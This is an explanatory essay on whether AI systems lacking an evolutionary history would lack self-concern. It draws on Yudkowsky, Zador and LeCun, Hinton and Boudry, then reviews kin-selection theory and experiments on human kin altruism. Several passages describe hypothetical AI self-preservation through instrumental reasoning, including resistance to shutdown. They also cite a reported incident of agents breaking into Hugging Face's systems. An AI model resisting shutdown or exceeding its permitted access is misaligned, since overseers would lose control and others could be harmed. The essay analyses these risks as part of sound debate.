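# Evolved Self-Concern and the Motives of Designed Minds

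## The argument that self-concern comes from evolution

Most people want to go on living, and most care more about their own children, parents and siblings than about strangers. According to evolutionary biologists, natural selection produced both traits because ancestors who looked after themselves and their families left more descendants. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if selection is why people value their own survival, then a mind built by engineers, which has no ancestors, need not value its own survival, and the engineers can choose what it values instead.

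The argument belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It depends on distinctions that people don't usually make in everyday talk. Self-concern means valuing one's own survival or welfare for its own sake. Kin concern means valuing the survival or welfare of relatives for its own sake, and more than that of strangers. Self-preserving behaviour means acting to avoid destruction, shutdown, replacement or alteration, whatever the motive. A courier who ducks a bullet only so that the parcel will arrive shows self-preserving behaviour, but the ducking is not evidence of self-concern.

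### Why a motive evolved and what the creature wants

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on AI and evolution in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit them. When all three hold, traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common without anyone planning it. Biologists call a trait that exists for this reason an adaptation.

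*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the most detailed early statement of the argument about machines, illustrates the process with an imaginary blob of chemistry in a primordial sea. The blob works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit but has no way to stay at that temperature. A chance mutation makes its membrane pulse, so it swims at random, reaches less crowded water and multiplies. A later mutation makes it change direction when the temperature passes 83 degrees. Over many generations that threshold falls to 81, and a matching reflex against cold appears. The blob has only reflexes, each present because earlier blobs that had it left more descendants, but an observer might now say that it is trying to stay at 80 degrees.

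The reason a trait evolved is different from the creature's own aim, if it has one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary adding machine that gains reproductive success by reaching the number 67. Its ancestors acquired separate reflexes: add 5 to 62, add 4 to 63, add 3 to 64. The machine has no reflex yet for 61, so it may well add 8 and miss, whereas a machine aiming at 67 would add 6. Yudkowsky borrows a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers".

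The same holds for feelings. Loyalty between friends probably spread because people who dropped their friends too readily lost allies they later needed. But loyal friends are not thinking about this, and Yudkowsky insists that their friendship is honest. Likewise, people who fear death are afraid of dying, not of having fewer descendants, and the fear usually persists in people who will never have any more. Concern for kin has a similar history, since relatives carry copies of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost, but parents love their children without making this calculation.

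The argument also requires a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only because they serve other goals. (Yudkowsky calls these "supergoals" and "subgoals".) Getting into the car serves driving to work, which serves earning money. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, an event has an 83 percent chance of bringing about an outcome worth 14.81 to an agent, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the outcome's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. An instrumental goal has no value of its own, so an agent that wanted to survive only for instrumental reasons would stop wanting to survive as soon as doing so no longer served its other goals, whereas self-concern, as a final goal, would remain.

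### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection put self-concern and kin concern into human beings.
2. A designed mind, meaning one whose makers choose how to build it, has no such history.
3. So a designed mind lacks self-concern and kin concern unless someone adds them.
4. So its makers can give it other goals.

Steps 3 and 4 don't follow from the earlier steps alone. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we assume that selection is the sole likely source of these motives. Rain may have wet the pavement yesterday, but a burst pipe could wet it today. Step 4 adds a claim about engineering skill. Even if a mind started with no goals of its own, it might be very hard to give it the right ones.

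Yudkowsky does defend the missing assumption about sources. He argues that human instincts are complex functional adaptations, with many interacting parts that took millions of years of selection to assemble, so they would not appear in source code by accident. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks self-concern simply comes with intelligence. How strong it is in general depends on whether self-concern needs such complex machinery, and on whether designers might copy that machinery without meaning to.

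### Yudkowsky's version: goals with an "I" in them

*Creating Friendly AI* makes the argument in a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Yudkowsky uses "selfishness" for any goal system that centres on its owner, not just for greed. Selection has worked mainly on the individual organism since the earliest competing life forms, and even where it favoured kindness to children, relatives or trading partners, it did so because that kindness improved the individual's own reproductive prospects. As a result, human goals have much the same structure from one person to the next, but they are built around the variable "I", which refers to someone different in each case. Concern for kin follows the same pattern, since parents everywhere put *my* child first and so favour different children.

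A mind without that variable would find some ordinary human ideas hard to grasp. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. Someone who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The AI can recognize the loss as an obstacle to modelling traffic, and so to reducing congestion, but nothing in its goals would lead it to see the loss as an attack on itself. It may well learn to distinguish its own insides from the outside world because doing so is useful, but that distinction need not matter to it any more than the one between memory and disk space. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI of this kind, if asked about its own welfare, would answer "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question and still see no reason to care.

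Yudkowsky argues that selection added a goal system centred on its owner to human minds, and that a mind that never had one has lost nothing. An unselfish AI would therefore have no self-interest to suppress, and so nothing to resent. Much of the section is aimed at the mistake of picturing such an AI as a human who has given up self-interest, or whose masters have trained it out. People who tend to picture it this way expect the buried self-interest to break out one day. Yudkowsky agrees that keeping a naturally selfish mind enslaved would be untenable, especially if it could rewrite itself. But the idea of machine rebellion as an uprising after long humiliation assumes emotions that evolved in the tribal politics of our ancestors.

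Yudkowsky considers whether a mind that thinks about itself would come to value itself for that reason alone. He answers that if self-reference were enough, a goal system would come to value the goal system, whereas people value the whole person, body included, and the whole person is what reproduces. Usefulness is not enough to produce self-concern either. Many of Yudkowsky's own plans depend on a computer, but that doesn't make the computer's welfare one of his final goals.

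Yudkowsky first claims that an AI with no evolved bias is as likely to start slanting its beliefs in favour of a random tadpole as in favour of itself. He then makes a concession that matters more today than it seemed to in 2001. Malfunctions tend to affect a system's internal structures, so errors that make an AI value part of itself may be more common than errors that make it value tadpoles. He argues that such errors should be no more likely than others to survive, but this assumes that the AI checks and repairs its own goals. An AI that can't do so might develop self-concern through malfunction, without having evolved it.

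### The same premises, and no alarm

Eighteen years later, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019), published on Scientific American's blog network, made a much shorter case from nearly the same starting point. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They argue that intelligence does not supply the goal and does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their account, animals have survival instincts because natural selection wired them in. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

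Their evidence comes mostly from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance when mates are at stake. Orangutans are clever and largely solitary. Zador and LeCun take this to show that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They may be right, but the evidence concerns dominance, not survival. A female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a fire. The essay's title and opening are about machines that kill to stay switched on, and this evidence gives no reason to fear them less.

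The two texts diverge from here. Zador and LeCun conclude that people are unlikely to end up under the control of machines by accident and that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". They would rather the public worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and widening inequality. LeCun has kept to this view. While still at Meta (formerly Facebook), he wrote in a post reported by Futurism that evolution had hardwired people for dominance or submission and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit". In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a run of incidents, including OpenAI's agents hacking the AI platform Hugging Face that July. LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed containment and said that the agents had done exactly what people had asked them to do.

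Yudkowsky does not find these premises reassuring. He says the purpose of the chapter on human-shaped thinking is not "to argue that we have nothing to worry about", and that films have taught people to worry about the wrong things. If the traffic controller's makers gave it smooth traffic as its only final goal, it might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would have no grudge against pedestrians and no wish to live, and would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad". On a larger scale, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose sole final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and which turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

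Yudkowsky observes that an AI with almost any lasting goal has a use for a future that contains some capable agent with that goal, and the simplest way to get one is to stay in existence. (Later writers named the general pattern instrumental convergence.) Such an AI would preserve itself without self-concern. A second AI with the same goals, even one newly arrived from another star, would serve its purpose just as well. An AI with a task that it can finish once and for all has no use for its own survival afterwards, and one whose final goal is to terminate itself never has any. In 2001, Yudkowsky did not think instrumental self-preservation was a fatal problem, because an instrumental goal cannot override the final goal it serves. A properly benevolent AI would therefore preserve itself only when doing so was benevolent. This argument depends entirely on getting the final goals right.

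LeCun's remark about the agents is less reassuring than he meant it to be. If they broke into another company's systems only because they were carrying out their task, they didn't need a survival instinct to do harm, as the traffic example was meant to illustrate. LeCun answers that better containment would have prevented the break-in, but that is a claim about engineering, and premises about evolution don't support it.

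### How a language model gets its motives, if it has any

The traffic controller of 2001 has goals that programmers chose and could in principle read. Developers make today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, differently. LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the main stages in *Learning Abstractions*. In pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text and learns to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, experts write good answers to many questions, and further training makes the model's answers more like theirs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. For computer programs and mathematical proofs, an automatic check can replace the human raters.

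No one writes a final goal into the system at any stage. The developers choose the text, the example answers and the ratings, and the system's dispositions result from training on them. This weakens step 2, because one could dispute whether a system produced this way counts as a designed mind. The training text is also a candidate for the burst pipe. A language model has no evolutionary history of its own, but it learns from text written mostly by people, who evolved to have self-concern and who write about fear of death, devotion to family and pleas for mercy.

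### Four questions in one

Part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and LeCun comes from treating the argument as a single claim. It contains or raises four questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

- Is a mind without self-concern possible?
- Is self-concern absent by default, unless someone puts it there?
- Can self-preserving behaviour arise by another route, without self-concern?
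- Can designers install the goals they want?

Possibility is the easiest claim to establish, since one example would be enough. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry gives the example of a chess program, which pursues checkmate with great skill but never resists being shut down one move before delivering it. A sceptic can answer that a chess program is hardly a mind. The general claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal is called the orthogonality thesis, and philosophers have debated it at length. Even if it is true, we can't infer from it which minds engineers will produce.

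Designed minds may lack self-concern by default, but several things could give it to actual AI systems, including the human text in pretraining and selection among the systems themselves. Boudry and Friederich think that human developers choosing among models resembles the domestication of animals and favours obedience, but they accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision could evolve selfish traits. In reply to people who proposed breeding AIs by testing them, Yudkowsky argued that selfishness adds nothing to the score of an AI that already tries to solve the test problem. He thought this breeding would probably produce a mind whose final goal is solving whatever problem it faces.

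Others deny that self-concern depends on ancestry. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a system cares about its existence only if it has to keep itself going, as a cell does, with parts that depend on one another and can fail. Today's language models don't meet these conditions, since what they write has no effect on whether they hold together. Di Paolo therefore agrees with LeCun about present systems. His reason would not cover every future system, however, because a robot that met the conditions would care about its survival even if it was built rather than evolved.

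In the same article, researchers disagree about the alternative route. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that human intelligence, the one case we know well, does not work this way, since a person who goes to fetch a coffee does not first make sure that nobody can stop them. Di Paolo holds that survival has to be a system's core goal and cannot be a subgoal. Hinton's position is compatible with step 3 of the argument, because an AI could lack self-concern entirely, as Yudkowsky and LeCun say, and still resist shutdown.

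Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "AI is like clay", which a designer can form into any shape. Most of his near-book-length text is about how to do this safely, and it warns that once an AI stops wanting to be friendly, "you've already lost". Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, as an example of setting the goal from outside. In Human Progress, Boudry proposes more specifically that goals should apply only while the system is running and stay open to further instructions, perhaps with a clause that sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. Boudry also rejects Asimov's Third Law, under which a robot must protect its own existence, because it would program in the self-preservation drive that AI did not get from evolution. These proposals all describe what a designer should want, but the designer of a language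 model then has to find text, examples and ratings that produce it.

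## Evolutionary theory of concern for self and kin

The argument about designed minds begins with the claim that natural selection gave human beings concern for themselves and their kin. Most biologists would accept some version of this claim, but the theory behind it is more specific than the word "programmed" suggests, and the details affect what anyone can infer about a mind with a different history.

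### Counting gene copies

If traits spread by raising their bearers' own reproduction, it is puzzling that some animals have fewer offspring in order to help others. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes an early attempt by the geneticist Ronald Fisher to explain one such case. Some caterpillars taste foul, which teaches predators to avoid their kind, but the one tasted usually dies. Fisher noticed that these caterpillars often live in groups of siblings. Protecting a sibling counts only half as much as protecting the caterpillar itself, but it may have a great many siblings. In the 1960s the British biologist William Hamilton turned this sort of reasoning into a general rule.

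The rule comes from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a rare variant makes its carriers help a relative, and each act of help costs the helper C offspring and gives the relative B extra offspring. People, like most animals, carry genes in pairs and pass on one of each pair, so a carrier's child has a one in two chance of inheriting the variant. By helping, the carrier loses C/2 copies from the next generation. The relative's extra children can have the variant only if the relative carries it too. If the chance of that is r, the expected gain is r × B/2 copies. The variant gains more than it loses when rB/2 is greater than C/2, which simplifies to

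rB − C > 0

This is Hamilton's rule, where r is relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, because whichever parent gave the helper the variant had a one in two chance of giving the same copy to the sibling. For first cousins r is 1/8, because three things must all have happened, each with a one in two chance. The helper must have inherited the variant from the parent related to the cousin, that parent's sibling must also carry it, and the sibling must have passed it on to the cousin.

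Suppose an individual gives up one offspring to help a relative have three more. If the relative is a full sibling, rB is 1.5, which exceeds the one offspring lost, so selection favours helping. The variant loses an average of 0.5 copies and gains 0.75. If the relative is a cousin, rB is only 0.375. The variant still loses 0.5 copies but gains less than 0.19, so selection works against helping. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for selection to favour the same sacrifice.

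Although people share nearly all their DNA with strangers, r is not close to 1 for everybody, because selection acts on differences. As Frank explains, Hamilton worked out in 1970 that r is properly a regression coefficient. It measures how far the recipient's genes depart from the population average, given how far the helper's do. Suppose the variant makes up 10 percent of the copies of its gene in the population. A helper with one copy out of two has 50 percent, which is 40 points above average. Full siblings of such helpers average 30 percent, which is 20 points above, so their r is 20/40, or 1/2. Strangers average 10 percent, so their r is zero. Helping them adds copies of the variant and of the other variants in the usual proportions, which leaves the variant's share of the population unchanged, and the helper's own reproductive loss then lowers that share.

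Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Beyond classical Hamilton's Rule. State distribution asymmetry and the dynamics of altruism*, get a similar result from a model that measures the effects of helping as changes in the risk of death. Helping raises the helper's risk and lowers the recipient's. If helpers assist whoever they meet, non-helpers get the same protection without the added risk and take over the population, even when everyone would be safer among helpers. Helping can spread only if helpers disproportionately assist other helpers.

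Comparing risks of death shows how much weight Hamilton's rule gives to an animal's own life. If a brother and sister have equal prospects of having children, selection favours the brother's accepting an extra 10 percentage points of risk when that cuts his sister's risk by more than 20 points. An animal that behaved this way would act as if its own life were worth two of its siblings' lives, a strong but limited preference for itself.

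Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's term, counts an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own offspring and its relatives, weighted by relatedness. If a woman has two children instead of three because she spent years helping her sister, who had three more as a result, the help still raised her inclusive fitness by 3 × 1/2 − 1, or 0.5.

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it harms the actor and benefits another, even if the actor has no motive. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather into a fruiting body that scatters some of them to new food. The cells that form the stalk cannot disperse, and they die, though they have no concern for kin or anything else. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that kinship is only one way of getting a positive r, which could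 also arise if altruists recognised one another or settled in the same places for some other reason. Hamilton's rule therefore explains why helping spreads, and kin concern is one mechanism that produces help in animals with minds complex enough to have it. Experiments on people are needed to find out how closely human feelings follow the rule.

### Parents, children and friends

Parental care is the most familiar case. A child's relatedness to each parent is 1/2, and a small child gains a great deal from help that takes relatively little from an adult. In 1972 the American biologist Robert Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chances of survival but reduces the parent's ability to invest in others, including those not yet born. Selection should therefore favour parents whose devotion depends on circumstances.

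Two years later Trivers used the same arithmetic to explain why parents and children quarrel. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child's relatedness is 1 to itself and 1/2 to a full sibling. Suppose another month of nursing benefits a baby by B and harms its future siblings by C. Selection on mothers favours weaning once C exceeds B, while selection on babies favours protesting until C is more than twice B. The theory therefore predicts that each side will give its own interests extra weight, even in the relationship where kin concern is usually strongest.

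Relatedness can't explain help between friends. Cremer and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, to show why such help is hard to explain. Suppose that when one individual helps another, the helper loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Two individuals who help each other gain 2 each, and two who don't help get nothing. If only one of them helps, the helper loses 1 and the free-rider gains 3. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing.

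In 1971 Trivers proposed that helping others can evolve through what he called reciprocal altruism. If the same individuals meet repeatedly and can stop helping those who don't return the favour, helping can benefit the helper in the long run. His example is a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying unless someone jumps in, while a rescue carries a one in twenty risk that both men will drown. If their positions are later reversed and the favour is returned, each has exchanged a one in two chance of death for about one in ten. Trivers suggested that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to manage such exchanges. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of loyal friendship.

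If this is right, concern for other people is as much a product of selection as concern for oneself. This makes it awkward to use the argument about designed minds to reassure the public, because a mind with no evolutionary history would by default lack our sympathy, our guilt and our reluctance to betray a friend as well as our selfishness. Yudkowsky accepted this, which is why his traffic controller can run people over without malice. In their essay, Zador and LeCun mostly discuss the traits we would be glad to see missing.

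### Why selection does not maximise survival

Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, argues that reproduction drives evolution and that survival matters only insofar as it contributes to reproduction. Selection therefore need not have made staying alive our deepest motive, as the phrase "survival of the fittest" can suggest. A peacock's tail uses up energy and attracts predators, but it evolved anyway because it attracts mates. Buss argues that men's taste for competitive risk evolved in the same way, and he cites as evidence that men die about seven years earlier than women. That figure is weaker evidence than the peacock's tail, since smoking and dangerous work also contribute to the gap, which varies a good deal between countries and decades.

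Animals that die in the course of reproducing illustrate this better. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim up a river, spawn once and die. Males of the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mate frantically for a few weeks and then all die because stress hormones wreck their immune systems. A female octopus usually stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of small glands near the eyes of octopuses that had already laid eggs. They abandoned the eggs, began eating again and lived much longer. Their bodies had been capable of surviving, but a signal from the glands had switched off feeding, one of the most basic self-preserving behaviours, at a stage when the mother's further survival would have added little to her reproduction.

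The same logic applies to ageing, which is a slower process. In 1957 the biologist George Williams proposed that selection can favour a gene that helps the young and harms the old, because fewer individuals live long enough to suffer the harm. If an animal has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year at any age, and produces one offspring on every birthday it reaches, a newborn will have four offspring on average. A mutation might give the animal a second offspring on its first birthday but kill it just before its tenth. The early effect adds 0.8 offspring to the average. The late effect removes every birth from the tenth birthday on, but only 11 percent of animals would have reached that age, so the average loss is about 0.54. Carriers therefore average 4.26 offspring, compared with 4 for other animals, and the mutation spreads even though it shortens their lives.

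Hamilton worked out the general mathematics in 1966. Selection against a cause of death is stronger the more reproduction still lies ahead at the age when it strikes. In the example, selection against something that kills just before the tenth birthday is about 13 percent as strong as selection against something that kills before the first. It falls to zero after the last reproduction, unless older individuals still help their descendants, as human grandparents often do.

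These results are mainly about bodies and only secondarily about motives. They show that selection does not favor an unconditional will to live, and that self-concern, where it evolved, should be limited. They don't show that an individual's wish to live rises and falls with its remaining reproduction. In people it doesn't, since many people in their eighties are as keen to avoid death as they were at thirty.

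### Carrying out adaptations

We should expect this mismatch between the motive and its evolutionary value if organisms are adaptation-executers. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) criticises biologists who treated animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness and then looked for evidence that they were succeeding. It argues that these biologists mistook the outcome of selection for the organism's own goal. An organism has its mechanisms because they worked well enough in its ancestors' environments, not because of anything in the present. When these mechanisms still produce adaptive behaviour, it is because today's conditions happen to resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

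Taste is the usual illustration. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now used in a world of cheap chocolate. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

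Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms contain goal-seeking parts, which adjust behaviour until the world matches a state the mind represents. A thirsty person looks for water, and a father who has lost his daughter in a crowd looks for her. But spreading one's genes is seldom one of these states. Adoptive parents can love a child who shares no recent ancestry with them, probably because attachment mechanisms respond to things like daily care, which usually went with kinship among our ancestors.

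So it is fair to call people programmed for self-concern if this means that selection gave them mechanisms whose goals include their own safety and comfort, but not if it means that they secretly want what selection favours. The argument about designed minds needs only the first meaning. Tooby and Cosmides also give some support to the argument's third step. In their view, intricate working parts like those of an eye have only two known sources, selection and deliberate manufacture by an intelligent maker, and a designed mind comes from a maker.

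### Is there a survival instinct?

If organisms carry out particular adaptations, which adaptation is self-concern? A sharp debate about this began with terror management theory, which the psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski introduced in 1984. The theory holds that people have a drive to stay alive but know that they will die. This conflict could produce paralysing terror, which people manage by believing in a cultural worldview and feeling that they live up to it. Parry (2015), in *Death Denial*, describes the theorists' first experiment, with municipal judges in Tucson. Judges who had just written about their own deaths set an average bond of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, while the others set an average of $50. The psychologists concluded that thinking about death had made the first group defend their society's values more fiercely.

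In 2006 the evolutionary psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos David Navarrete disputed the theory's starting point. They argued that natural selection is unlikely to have produced a general survival instinct, because survival involves many problems that need different solutions. An animal that meets a snake needs to back away, one that is cold needs shelter, and one that smells rotten meat needs to leave it alone. Selection can produce a mechanism that responds to a recurring situation in a way that tends to work, but a general goal of staying alive specifies neither the situation nor the response.

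Navarrete and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler had made a similar case a year earlier, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?* If Alaskan salmon had a survival instinct, they would stay in the ocean during the breeding season, away from the grizzly bears that line the streams. Salmon may fear predators, but they almost certainly don't fear death. Human fears are similarly specific. Buss notes that people tend to develop fears of snakes, spiders, darkness, heights and strangers, all of which probably endangered our ancestors. Far fewer people have a phobia of cars, which kill many more of us now.

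Kirkpatrick also told Parry that if self-awareness had brought a debilitating terror of death, selection would have eliminated self-awareness long before anyone invented a religion to relieve that terror. This argument counts against a version of the theory in which the terror came first and relief came much later. It is weaker if the terror was mild, or if ways of coping with it developed alongside self-awareness.

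Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007) reject this criticism in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*. They say that evolution has predisposed human beings "in many ways toward continued life", and that this conflicts with the knowledge that life will end. They also object that their critics define instinct too narrowly. By that definition, language and sociability could not be instincts either, because they are also general.

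A story Parry tells about Pyszczynski supports them on this point, although it counts against their theory in another way. Pyszczynski found a lump on his neck while playing volleyball, and a doctor told him it might be lymphoma. He thought about how to find the best cancer specialist, not about his self-esteem or his cultural beliefs. The lump turned out to be a harmless cyst. Selection cannot have tuned any ancestral mechanism to lymphoma or oncologists. Pyszczynski understood that something he could not see might kill him, and he made plans to stop it. People who can do this have what deserves to be called a general concern for survival, whether or not selection built it as a unit.

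The experiments don't settle whether it did. Landau and colleagues count more than 300 that support terror management theory. Navarrete and Fessler got similar effects by asking people to imagine problems that had nothing to do with death, and Fessler told Parry that it was enough to have them think about a task they would need help with, such as building a house. Other psychologists have had trouble replicating some of the original findings. Even if every result held up, the experiments would show only that thoughts of death change people's judgments, which could happen whether the wish to live comes from one mechanism or many.

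The case against a survival instinct supports Yudkowsky's claim that human instincts are too complex to turn up in source code by accident, since self-concern would then consist of dozens of mechanisms, such as a fear of heights, a dislike of rotten food and a sensitivity to exclusion from the group. But it also undermines Zador and LeCun's simpler account, in which evolution gave animals one survival instinct that engineers can leave out. People's general wish to live may come from many specific fears and attachments, together with foresight and an understanding of death. If so, the general wish is not itself a complex adaptation, and a mind with foresight and different wants might come to want to live too. Kirkpatrick and Navarrete's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what selection could have built and doesn't address what a thinking creature might work out for itself.

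### The dispute over inclusive fitness

The theory of kin concern has provoked an unusually bitter argument. In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist Edward O. Wilson published a paper in *Nature* on eusociality, the way of life of ants, termites and honeybees, in which most members of a colony work and few reproduce. Biologists had long regarded the explanation of eusociality as the great success of Hamilton's theory, and Wilson himself had done a lot to popularise that explanation in the 1970s.

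Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that inclusive fitness calculations work only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the effects of behaviour are small and additive. Where the calculations do work, they said, ordinary models of natural selection give the same answer more simply. They also argued that high relatedness is better seen as a consequence of eusociality than as its cause. In their account, colonies begin when a female builds a nest worth defending and a mutation keeps her daughters from leaving it. They treat the workers as part of the queen's means of reproducing, so they see no need to ask what the workers gain from helping.

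The following year, Patrick Abbot and 136 other biologists replied in the same journal that the paper misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence. They argued that inclusive fitness needs no more restrictive assumptions than natural selection does, and that it has produced predictions that field studies have supported. For example, because of how ants inherit their genes, a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to a full sister but only 1/4 to a brother. The theory therefore predicts that workers will favour sisters when they raise the brood, and in many species they do.

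The two sides still have not agreed on a common formulation. Argasinski and Rudnicki summarized the debate in 2019. They found that most researchers agree a gene for altruism can spread only if benefit times relatedness exceeds cost, but that there is "huge disagreement" about what the three terms mean. Some define relatedness as the probability that the recipient carries the helping gene, and others as a regression coefficient. Argasinski and Rudnicki's own model yields the classic rule only in simple cases. If individuals stay in the role of helper or recipient for some time, as when a sick animal needs feeding for weeks, deaths change the mix of roles among helpers and non-helpers, and an additional term appears beside cost and benefit. In 2025 the economist Matthijs van Veelen proposed a general version of the rule that was meant to end the argument.

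Frank thinks biologists disagree much less about nature than the quarrel suggests, since the rival methods usually give roughly the same predictions for the same problem. He also points out that Hamilton always regarded population genetics, the older mathematics of gene frequencies, as the more basic theory. Hamilton did his calculations with population genetics or game theory and used inclusive fitness to interpret the answers. Some of what Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson said about the difficulty of calculating with inclusive fitness would therefore not have surprised him.

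The argument about designed minds doesn't depend on which side is right. Its first step is that selection produced people's concern for themselves and their kin, and both sides believe that selection produces social behaviour. They disagree about how to calculate selection's effects and about what came first in the evolution of insect colonies. Even someone who sides entirely with Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson has no reason to think that parents' love for their children comes from anything other than selection. The outcome of the dispute matters more for exact predictions, such as how steeply concern should fall from a child to a cousin, or how far AI systems that reproduced with variation would come to favour their own copies. Researchers have already tested Hamilton's rule in populations of simulated robots.

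## Studies of how people treat themselves and their kin

Since people don't calculate fitness, they may not weigh their relatives' interests in the proportions that Hamilton's rule sets. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have therefore measured how much people will give up for relatives and studied what leads them to treat someone as a relative.

### What people will give up

In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) asked people whom they would help in imaginary situations. The participants included students in the United States and Japan, according to a textbook from Lumen Learning. When lives were at stake, people chose close relatives over distant ones, the young over the old, the healthy over the sick and the rich over the poor. For everyday favours, they gave kinship less weight and preferred to help the sick and the poor.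 A wish to look kind would not explain why people favoured the healthy when lives were at stake. Natural selection might, since a healthy young relative is more likely to have children in future, but so might a belief that rescuers should save whoever has the most life left.

Students who only imagine rescuing someone don't have to sacrifice anything. In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) had participants endure real pain to benefit another person. Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair, with their knees at a right angle, a skiing exercise that becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer they held the position, the more money went to a person whose identity they knew in advance. For 24 Oxford students the rate was 40 pence per 20 seconds, so two minutes earned a cousin £2.40.

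The Oxford students held out longest for themselves, less long for parents and siblings, and less again for grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews. They held out at least as long for cousins as for this last group, and the men held out longer. In a second experiment, 40 London students again tended to try less hard for more distant relatives, but they tried about as hard for a parent or sibling as for themselves. The researchers also tested Zulu participants in South Africa, and concluded that people in both cultures do more for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness.

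This design can't test Hamilton's rule, because holding on longer increases both the pain and the reward. Levy and Lo (2022) made that criticism in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making* and used a fixed reward instead. They asked 256 people in the United States and Israel for the most they would pay so that a particular relative would receive $50, or 100 shekels in Israel. Under the rule, the limit for the $50 reward is r × B, which is $25 for a full sibling, $6.25 for a cousin and nothing for a stranger. The payments were real, and participants did best by naming their true limit.

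The average answers came close to these predictions for everyone except identical twins. Individual answers varied much more, and relatedness explained only about 31 percent of that variation. In Levy and Lo's simplest regression, an extra 0.1 of relatedness raised the offer by about 6.5 percent of the gift, whereas the rule implies 10 percent.

Identical twins have the same genes, so by the rule people should value $50 for their twin as highly as $50 for themselves, but participants offered substantially less. Levy and Lo suggest that people feel their own pleasure and suffering more keenly than anyone else's, even a twin's. If that is right, people's self-concern is for the body whose pains they feel, even when another body has the same genes.

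Levy and Lo also asked what risk of death people would accept to save a relative's life. For a sibling, the rule sets the limit at 50 percent. For most kinds of relative, the average answer exceeded the rule's limit, which Levy and Lo attribute to "cheap talk", since nobody had to take the risk. Answers about hypothetical rescues may therefore understate how much people value their own lives.

Outside the laboratory, kinship is only one of the influences on how people treat their relatives. Bowles and Posel (2005), in *Genetic relatedness predicts South African migrant workers' remittances to their families*, calculated how much money each worker would send home to maximise inclusive fitness. The calculation helped to predict what workers sent but accounted for less than a third of it. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travel further to see closer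 relatives. Emotional closeness explained this pattern among distant relatives, but people went further for parents, children and siblings even after accounting for emotional closeness.

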